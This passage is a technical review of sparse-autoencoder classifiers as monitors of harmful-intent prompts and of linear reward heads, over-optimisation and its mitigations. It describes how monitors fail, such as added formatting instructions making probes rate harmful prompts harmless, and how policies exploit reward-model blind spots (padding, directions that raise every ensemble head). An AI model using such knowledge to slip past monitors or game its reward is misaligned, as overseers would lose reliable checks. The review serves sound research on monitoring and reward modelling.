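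Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives in its usual form:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z_1| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. A top-k SAE can omit the penalty because its selection step already limits the number of active features. Researchers often fix every direction d_i at length 1 so that training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

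To build a classifier, a developer freezes the SAE, runs labelled prompts through the model and the SAE, and fits logistic regression to the feature values. SAEs have so many features that, before fitting, most studies keep only those whose average values differ most between the two classes.

### Why a threshold can express a conjunction

Because of the selection step, the SAE and the linear classifier together form a small neural network. Without that step, the classifier would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is another linear probe. The network's hidden layer is trained to reconstruct activations, and only its output layer is trained on the labels.

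Such a network can represent interactions. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it computes AND. A linear classifier that also receives a and b can compute XOR as a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

An SAE may or may not learn such a unit. Suppose the model writes a and b along perpendicular unit vectors v_a and v_b, so that h = a·v_a + b·v_b. One possible SAE has a feature for a and a feature for b. Another has three features: "a without b", which is ReLU(a − b); "b without a", which is ReLU(b − a); and "both", which is √2·ReLU(a + b − 1) and has a decoder direction halfway between v_a and v_b. The table shows the feature values and the sparsity penalty before multiplying by λ.

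| a | b | Two-feature SAE | Penalty | Three-feature SAE | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct all four activations exactly. On the three-feature SAE, a linear classifier gets XOR by adding the first two features. On the two-feature SAE, it is stuck with a and b, exactly as it would be on the raw activations. **Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE has learned the conjunction a monitor needs.**

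The sparsity penalty favours the three-feature SAE, whose penalty is 0.59λ lower each time a and b occur together. But that SAE uses an extra feature, and the total number of features is fixed. Training is more likely to assign a feature to a combination that is common in the SAE's training text than to a rare one, however much the rare one matters for safety.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, illustrate the same choice with "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE must either have a separate feature for the company or represent it with the "star" and "coffee" features, which can't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. Conversely, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together in the training activations.

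### SAE classifiers against ordinary probes

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024), an early test from Anthropic, reports preliminary results for classifiers trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. On synthetic prompts, classifiers trained on each SAE feature's highest value over the whole prompt (max-pooling) did as well as classifiers trained on raw activations, or slightly better. On prompts written by people, classifiers trained on raw activations did slightly better in the larger of the two models tested.

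The most encouraging result came from a shifted test set of prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 there, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probe. But the SAE had an unusual advantage, since biology text made up 90% of its training mix.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, and took activations from the last token of each prompt at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE classifiers used logistic regression on 16 or 128 features. The baselines on raw activations included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs.

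To avoid choosing methods based on test results, they imagined a developer who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether making SAE classifiers available improved the developer's test results. With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have chosen an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered average test performance.

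Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help more when training data were poor. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0% to 50%. Because wrong labels make validation data unreliable, they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression in that condition. SAE features did not help on average in any of the three conditions. On eight tasks with shifted test data, the SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

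An earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels reported a clear advantage for SAE features when many labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their later results as substantially more negative.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage. Max-pooling lets a classifier use the whole prompt, and a fair baseline must be able to do the same, so they added an attention probe to the baselines.

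| SAE classifier | Raw-activation baselines | How often the SAE classifier won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage of max-pooled SAE features disappeared once the baseline could also read every token.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the test closest to real monitoring. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They added text designed to defeat safety training to some harmful prompts, and made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test set of 3,850 prompts used different source datasets and different additions than the training set, such as asking for synonyms of the prompt's key words.

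A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary held-out prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted ones. A classifier using the single best SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, SAE classifiers fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts but were distinctly worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they thought a classifier with only a few meaningful features would be less able to learn accidental patterns. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, their team deprioritized SAE research.

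Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared max-pooled SAE features with a raw-activation probe on the last token, in tests for harassment, violence, false answers and film-review sentiment. The SAE features generally did better, except on sentiment when there was little training data. But they did not include an attention probe, the baseline against which SAE features had lost much of their advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. In two of four tests on shifted data, SAE features generalised worse than the last-token probe. The clearest failures came when the training data was in English and the test data was in other languages, the kind of shift where Bricken and colleagues had seen the largest gain.

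They also tried adding a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and fitting a linear probe to the raw activation at the end. This method needed the fewest labelled examples and matched the SAE classifiers when data were plentiful, but the added question requires extra computation for every text. Combining the two methods helped little further.

No 2026 study seems to have overturned these results with a similarly broad comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and advises developers with a known target to start with a well-tuned probe on the original activations. It attributes part of the disagreement over classification to the choice of baseline. SAE classifiers can still do better on particular tasks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that the technology firm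 Rakuten tested probes on both SAE features and original activations for detecting personal data, and deployed the SAE version.

### Why the gains are small

Part of the explanation is that SAEs lose information. Smith and colleagues measured this by training a linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the original probe's on ordinary test prompts but 0.048 lower on shifted ones. The decoder is linear, so any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear classifier on the complete set of SAE features. The drop therefore can't come from restricting the classifier to a few features.

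Bricken and colleagues recovered the lost information by training a second classifier on the residual h − ĥ and adding its output to that of the first. The combination matched raw activations where SAE features alone had done worse. Oddly, the residual alone did about as well as the combination or the raw activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes feature values too small, which leaves part of every feature in the residual.

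SAEs that keep more features active work better, as expected if lost information is the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of active features mattered more than the total number. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) report that an SAE with about 262,000 features, of which 259 were active on average, did worse at spam detection than one with 16,384 features and 408 active.

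The SAE may also never have learned the relevant features. Smith and colleagues closed about half of the gap to the raw-activation probe by training their SAEs further on chat conversations, and extra biology text helped Bricken and colleagues on all but the human-written prompts. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to say how many a typical SAE misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial data with known features, of which SAEs recovered only 9%. Such figures depend heavily on the setup. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 features with k = 20 but 23.4% with k = 50.

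A concept may also be spread over several features. Kantamneni and colleagues give the example of detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One SAE feature detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. If the SAE has a French counterpart to this feature, training a classifier only on English provides no signal to give it weight.

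In a related problem called absorption, a specialised feature replaces a broader one on some inputs. Suppose an SAE has a feature for weapons that stays at zero for grenades because a separate grenade feature includes the weapon direction. A linear probe on the raw activation would still detect that direction. The SAE classifier needs a separate weight for the grenade feature, which it can learn only if grenades appear in its training data.

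Smith and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a small classifier little useful information. An SAE may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, so choosing a few features does not favour the real ones. They suspect several of these causes operate together.

None of these explanations concerns interactions, and the tasks may not have required the conjunctions that an SAE can supply. A linear probe was already nearly perfect on harmful intent. Tillman and Mossing provide a more direct check. They ran their max-pooled classifier on the encoder's weighted sums without the selection step, which a feature needs to express a conjunction within a token. The classifier did about as well as before, so the SAE's advantage in their tests probably came from pooling across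 tokens in a useful set of directions.

### Finding what a probe has wrongly learned

Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs are valuable for interpretability as well as accuracy. A developer can see what a classifier trained on SAE features relies on by looking at the texts that activate each feature, whereas the weights of an ordinary linear probe are hard to interpret.

Bricken and colleagues found a feature that their SAE classifier treated as strong evidence of harmlessness. The feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics. Such instructions happened to be more common in the harmless training prompts. When the researchers added them to harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation probe rated almost all of those prompts harmless. The raw-activation probe had learned the same false cue, but the SAE made it easy to find.

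Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a question mark detector, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before comparing the classifiers. This probably also improved the linear probe's results on shifted data, so their comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

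But ordinary probes can also reveal these flaws. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 by responding mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were also on punctuation. The SAE still has a practical advantage, because it divides the evidence into many features that a developer can inspect separately, and public databases already describe many of them.

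SAE features have been less successful at explaining a probe's mistakes. In a 2026 student project, Wiryadi looked for features that were more common when probes that detect high-stakes conversations made errors. On Llama 3.1 8B, some features were 10–15% more prevalent in errors than in correct predictions and loosely matched technical and financial topics. On Gemma 3 12B, the method produced nothing useful.

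### Products of SAE features

If the SAE has learned features for a and b but not for their conjunction, a developer can give the classifier the product of the two activations, z_a·z_b, as an extra input. Oldfield and colleagues propose this as future work, partly because products of recognisable concepts would be easier to understand than the products of raw activation values in their polynomial probes. Nobody seems to have published a direct test.

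In the experiment closest to giving a linear classifier products of SAE features, Koromilas and colleagues put the products in the SAE's decoder instead. Their PolySAE adds products of two and three features to the reconstruction. They then classified text with a single feature from either PolySAE or an ordinary SAE, so the classifier never received a product. Across four language models, PolySAE features had an average F1 about 8% higher than ordinary ones. In the top-k versions, F1 rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 Small but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. Their main comparison has no raw-activation baseline.

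Putting products of features in the decoder could remove conjunctions from the classifier's input. If the decoder can build "Starbucks" from "star" and "coffee", a separate Starbucks feature is less necessary, and without one a linear classifier would need the product of the "star" and "coffee" features as an input.

Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees on SAE features. A decision tree checks features in sequence, so the effect of one feature can depend on those before it. The trees did worse than logistic regression on the same features. This is weak evidence against interactions between features, because a tree five levels deep can use at most five features for any one prompt, while logistic regression can add up hundreds.

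*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) offers a way to test whether interactions between SAE features affect a model's behaviour. The method keeps random subsets of the active features and calculates how much of the resulting change in behaviour the features' separate effects explain, and how much more pairs of features explain. If pairs explain much more, products of features would be more promising as inputs to a monitoring classifier, although the pairs that affect behaviour may not be the ones that determine a safety label.

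One difficulty with a direct test would be the number of pairwise products. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million, and most are almost always zero. If two features are independent and each is active on 1% of prompts, their product is active on one prompt in 10,000, so a typical training set would contain very few examples from which to learn its weight.

Selecting 128 features first would reduce the number of pairs to 8,128. But the usual selection method keeps the features whose averages differ most between the classes, and in a balanced XOR of a and b, neither feature's average differs. This method would therefore discard both features before their product was computed.

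## Experiments on reward heads and over-optimisation

Unlike most of the probes and SAE classifiers described earlier, a reward head is usually trained together with the layers below it, and its score is then used to train a policy. Experiments so far suggest that a reward model's errors come more from its features and preference data than from the head's linear form, although hardly any have tested the head separately.

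### Changes that a reward head ignores

A reward head computes r = w·h + b. If a change v in the activation is orthogonal to w, meaning that w·v = 0, then

w·(h + v) + b = w·h + b

and the reward stays the same however large v is. Suppose h held only a response's politeness and accuracy, and w = (1, 2). A response at (3, 1) and a politer but less accurate one at (5, 0) would both earn 5 + b. The set of all such changes is the null space of the head. With 4,096-dimensional activations, it has 4,095 dimensions.

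If training makes a policy more evasive and the direction for evasiveness is orthogonal to w, the average reward therefore does not reflect the change. A separate probe on the same activations could still detect it. A nonlinear head is also insensitive to some changes, as any function that turns thousands of numbers into one must be. But a linear head is insensitive to the same directions for every prompt and response, while a nonlinear head's score can depend on length for some prompts and not for others.

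Moving within the null space earns no reward, so a policy moves there only as a side effect. Over-optimisation requires the opposite fault, a direction that has weight in w but no real value. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, analyse this fault in a case where the linear form is exactly right. The true reward is θ·h, and the head's weights are θ + e, where the error e lies in directions that the true reward ignores. The activations follow a normal distribution, and e·h is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. On average, the chosen response achieves

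1/√(1 + ρ²)

of the true reward that a perfect head would have obtained, where ρ² is the variance of e·h divided by the variance of θ·h. If the two variances are equal, the policy gets 71% of the attainable reward. A head of the right form can thus mislead a policy simply by having the wrong weights.

### Frozen and trained features

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative comparison of features in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They built reward models from Gemma 2B in two ways, either freezing the language model and training only a nonlinear head, or training a linear head together with the layers beneath it. The table shows the percentage of preferences each model predicted correctly, with the frozen model first.

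| Training comparisons | Data like the training set | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 66.1 | 68.8 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 | 68.2 / 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 73.4 | 69.5 / 71.2 |

With 400,000 comparisons, the linear head on trained features beat the nonlinear head on frozen features by 8.3 points on familiar data. The frozen model hardly improved between 8,000 and 400,000 comparisons, even with a nonlinear head, which suggests that its last layer lacked the relevant information in a usable form.

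Training the features did harm in one case. With only 8,000 comparisons, it lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the head's random starting weights, which distort the pretrained features during training. Their remedy is to keep the original layer that predicts the next token and train it alongside the reward head:

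L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text

L_text is a text-generation loss. In the version that worked best, it is low when the model gives the preferred responses a high probability. With α = 0.01 and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 70.3% to 78.7%.

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage of trained features also depended on the data. They fitted small MLPs and boosted decision trees to frozen Gemma 2B activations and compared them with fine-tuned language models. The frozen-feature models did as well or better when labels were scarce or unreliable, and they kept up throughout on harmlessness preferences. On helpfulness, they fell behind the fine-tuned Gemma model as the labels became more numerous and accurate.

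Much of a trained reward model's computation happens far below the head. The last activation is a sum of contributions from every layer, so *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) splits the reward exactly into one term per attention module or MLP. In Skywork, a Llama-based reward model, the largest term in one helpfulness comparison was 5.60, from the last MLP. Nadaf then replaced each component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one. Replacing the last MLP's output had almost no effect, while replacing the first MLP's changed the reward by 30.31. Across three comparisons, the sizes of the terms and the effects of replacement had an average rank correlation of −0.26. Three comparisons are a small sample, but they illustrate why the head's weights alone do not explain how a reward model reaches its score.

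### Linear and nonlinear heads

Yang and colleagues also used trained features to compare a linear head with one that had a layer of 1,024 units, followed by a ReLU and a linear output. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and on its Chat-Hard part, which consists of deliberately tricky comparisons. Each cell gives the linear head's result first.

| Base model | Training comparisons | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard |
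|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 69.5 / 66.8 | 40.8 / 41.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 71.5 / 70.8 | 40.1 / 42.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 78.3 / 78.4 | 52.4 / 54.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 79.5 / 77.6 | 54.6 / 55.3 |

They repeated these four comparisons with a different text loss. Across all eight comparisons, both heads averaged 73.4. The linear head scored higher in four, the nonlinear head scored higher in three, and they tied in one. Adding another layer to the nonlinear head raised accuracy slightly on two benchmarks and lowered it on a third.

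Chat-Hard is the exception, with the nonlinear head scoring 0.7 to 2.0 points higher in all eight comparisons. This could mean that judging tricky response pairs more often depends on interactions, but the evidence is thin. All eight comparisons used the same test questions, and the two setups differed in more than the head, because Yang and colleagues gave the text loss a tenth of the weight when training the linear head.

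Other studies vary the head without isolating its linearity. *IntelliAsk* (2026) reports that small transformer heads outperformed MLP heads on a frozen gpt-oss-20b model when scoring research questions, but the comparison has no linear head. ArmoRM, a reward model that Nadaf also examined, has 19 linear heads for different objectives and a gate that weights them according to the prompt:

r = g_1(x)·(w_1·h + b_1) + … + g_19(x)·(w_19·h + b_19)

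The gate can supply exactly the interaction that the length example needed.

No published experiment seems to train policies against linear and nonlinear heads on identical features and compare when the true reward starts to fall. Accuracy on preference benchmarks is a poor substitute for this comparison. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) finds that a linear head on frozen vision-language features can make a strong reward model, but that higher preference accuracy need not lead to better best-of-N choices. Retraining the reward model on the policy's own verified outputs improved its choice of image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

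### How the true reward rises and falls

The standard measurements of over-optimisation date from 2022. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which grows as the policy's distribution of responses moves away from the original one. For best-of-N sampling it is approximately

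KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With d = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions stayed accurate up to N = 60,000.

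Larger proxies let the policy reach a higher gold score. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and for reinforcement learning only β had to change. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger proxies barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

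All the reward models in these experiments, including the gold model, produced their score with a single-number head on a GPT-3 network. A larger proxy therefore had better features but the same kind of head. If the proxy and gold heads were linear, as is usual, the "true" reward was itself a weighted sum of features from a larger network, and over-optimisation can occur even when a linear head can represent the true reward.

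The causes of the decline are less clear. In Yu and colleagues' linear model, the true reward of the chosen response keeps growing with N, but more slowly than it should. Gao and colleagues derive a similar result for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or confined to a narrow range, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true score. A fall in true reward must therefore have another cause, such as occasional very large errors. Another possible cause is a missing interaction. A head that always gives longer answers higher scores will select longer and longer answers as N grows, which lowers the true reward on every question that calls for a short one. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the decline this explains.

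Later studies reproduced the rise and fall with open models, noisy labels and tasks with checkable answers. They also found ways to reduce it without a larger reward model. Yang and colleagues used a text loss to protect the features. Choosing the best of 405 responses with their reward model, based on Mistral 7B, gave a gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary one. Their default head was nonlinear, while the ordinary model's was linear, but the RewardBench results suggest that the text loss matters more.

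### Disagreement between reward models

Several methods try to detect over-optimisation without a gold score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train several complete reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a high score is wrong. They combine the scores R_1 to R_k in three ways:

- the mean, (R_1 + … + R_k)/k
- the minimum, min(R_1, …, R_k)
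- the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores

The table applies these formulas to made-up scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Overrated by some models | 4, 1, 3, 0, 4 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Overrated by all models | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

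The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the second response below the sound one, but the mean does not. All three methods rank the third response first because the models all make the same error.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five proxy reward models, using Pythia models. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the gold scores. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. They found no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised variance among its scores, but they did find it when they used the mean score with noisy labels.

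Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

The five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training data. If raters prefer padded answers, all five will learn to reward padding, and their scores will agree. The models will also share errors caused by the form of the head. In the earlier example of a patch that edits the right file but contains useless code, every linear head fitted to the same two features overvalues the patch by the same amount.

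### Several heads on one network

Running five reward models costs about five times as much as running one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduce the cost by putting several linear heads on one shared network and taking the lowest score:

r = min(w_1·h + b_1, …, w_k·h + b_k)

One experiment trained a policy with 1.3 billion parameters against a single reward model, three separate reward models or one reward model with three heads, and measured the true score with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters. With the single reward model, the gold score showed the usual rise and then fall. The three-headed model led to a similar gold score to the three separate models, but took one pass through the training data instead of three.

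Like the earlier detectors that combined several linear probes, the minimum of several linear heads can represent interactions. For features that are 0 or 1, min(a, b) equals a AND b, and min(a + b, 2 − a − b) equals a XOR b. But if each head is trained separately to predict the same preferences from the same features, all of them approach the same linear fit, and training does not push them toward the different functions needed to represent an interaction.

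The heads can still differ in directions that the training data do not cover. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to w is a multiple of h_1 − h_2, the difference between the two responses' activations. If the shared layers stay frozen and training does not shrink the weights, gradient descent leaves each head's random starting weights unchanged in every direction orthogonal to all these differences. A response whose activations move far in such a direction makes the heads' scores diverge. This gives only limited protection, because three independent random weights are all positive along any one such direction one time in eight. If the three weight vectors are linearly independent, there is always a direction that raises all three scores, and a policy optimised hard enough could find it.

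Disagreement among reward heads that share the same features cannot reveal a difference that those features do not encode. If the network gives working code and plausible but broken code the same activation, each head gives both the same score, and adding more heads does not help. Separate reward models can in principle develop different features, although models that start from the same pretrained network may not differ much.

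Ahmed and colleagues cite two earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement between heads on a shared network was only weakly related to actual error on summarisation tasks. Eisenstein and co-workers found that ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that shared networks may do better on the more open-ended questions in their dataset, but they tested only three heads on one dataset, which is not enough to settle the matter.

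Sun and colleagues tested ensembles on frozen features, averaging either ten MLPs or ten sets of decision trees. They trained 12,000 models in less than a day on ordinary processors. The ensembles improved performance when labels were noisy, but they helped less when only about 5% of labels were wrong. Because the features were frozen, the improvement must have come from more cautious or less noisy readouts of them.

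### Uncertainty from the last layer

A developer can estimate how unfamiliar a response is without training several heads. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) does this with the reward model's last activation alone. The estimate is proportional to

u = √(hᵀM⁻¹h)

where M is a matrix that adds up hhᵀ over the training responses, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse. The policy then receives a lower reward where u is high.

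If activations are two-dimensional, with 100 training responses at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), adding the identity matrix once gives an M with 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1/√101, or about 0.10, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Shifts in the null space of w can therefore change the uncertainty even though they do not change the reward, so the formula will also penalise harmless novelty there.

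The formula comes from linear regression, where it measures how precisely the data determine the weights if the true reward is linear in h. It therefore cannot be used to detect when that assumption is false. Suppose the training data contain thousands of patches that edit the right file but have the wrong code. The uncertainty for another such patch is tiny, but the linear head still overvalues it. The formula also cannot reveal consistent mistakes by raters, because it does not include the labels. Finally, u does not reflect properties that the last layer does not encode.

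### Outliers in a compressed representation

*InfoRM* (2024) changes the representation before looking for unusual responses. It inserts an information bottleneck, a compressed representation that keeps what predicts preferences and discards the rest. In its standard form, a bottleneck Z between an input X and a target Y maximises

I(Z; Y) − β·I(Z; X)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another, and a larger β forces more compression. The paper plots responses from before and after reinforcement learning in this space. Over-optimised responses consistently appear as outliers, and a score called CSI uses those outliers to detect over-optimisation.

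In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to over-optimised responses, because the activations were more scattered and harder to interpret. The successor paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), finds the same contrast between ordinary models and those with a bottleneck, and limits its outlier measure and training penalty to the latter. Developers therefore cannot simply add this detector to an existing reward model.

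Compression also creates a new way to miss failures. If a property did not help predict preferences in the training data, the bottleneck discards it, and a policy can change that property without producing an outlier. A property that predicted preferences for bad reasons, such as padding, stays in the representation, but padded responses will stand out only if they are longer than the normal responses used for comparison.

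### Penalising unfamiliar responses in best-of-N sampling

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with a prediction task. They take the activation T(x, y) at one layer of a frozen reward model and train a second, smaller network P to predict it from the prompt and response. P learns only from typical responses, so its error should be larger on unusual ones. The method, which they call caution, chooses the response with the highest value of

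r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

They used Llama-3.2-3B to generate the responses and an OpenAssistant reward model to score them. They trained P only on responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best value of N, followed by the percentage at N = 512.

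| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward and caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The combination worked best on GSM8K. On the other two tests, avoiding strange responses and ignoring the reward worked better than using the reward at all.

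P has to predict familiar activations well and unfamiliar ones badly. A larger version had about half the prediction error of a smaller one (0.127 against 0.242) but led to lower accuracy at N = 512 (80.2% against 82.2%), probably because it also learned to predict unfamiliar activations. The choice of target also mattered. When P had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

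The supporting theorem assumes a linear model with true weights θ and learned weights θ + e. It also assumes that typical activations span a small subspace in which the learned reward is correct, so all the error lies outside it. Under these assumptions, a suitable penalty that grows with a response's distance from the subspace gives an advantage over ordinary best-of-N sampling that grows at least in proportion to √(log N). The theorem therefore doesn't cover errors on familiar responses. If typical training responses already include padding, or the right files with the wrong code, P predicts their activations well and the penalty stays small.

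In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect solution first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. But the solution also lacked the answer format that the prompt required. P was trained on responses that usually followed the format, so part of the method's gain may have come from avoiding badly formatted answers.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Researchers use ensembles and measures of unfamiliarity to find responses that a reward model scores too highly. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related fault called oversensitivity, where a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers. One example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers, but the Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock,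 who did not win that year, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

Two measures replace the usual notion of accuracy. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. On the Wimbledon question with ε = 3, Skywork had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%.

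A reward model can be perfect on the first measure and poor on the second. Let an answer's true quality u be a whole number, and let its score be

r = s·u + c + η

where η is an error between −s/2 and s/2. A better answer then always scores higher, so the model would get a perfect mark on an ordinary preference benchmark. But two equally good answers almost never score the same. If η is uniformly distributed and ε is a fraction of s, specificity is ε(2 − ε) and discriminative ability for neighbouring levels of quality is 1 − ε²/2. The average of the two is never more than 5/6, whatever the tolerance.

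Such errors matter because reinforcement learning compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. If the responses are equally good, η alone determines which ones training encourages. Because η can depend on style or on which tennis player the response names, it does not average out like random noise, and a policy can learn to raise it.

A linear head gives two answers to a prompt equal scores only if the difference between their activations lies in the null space of w. It is therefore partly desirable that most directions don't affect the score. But the same w has to be orthogonal to the irrelevant differences on every prompt, and a difference in style that is irrelevant on one prompt may matter on another. This is again an interaction, here between style and prompt, and it is a reason to suspect that linear heads worsen oversensitivity, although Viswanathan and colleagues do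 not compare heads.

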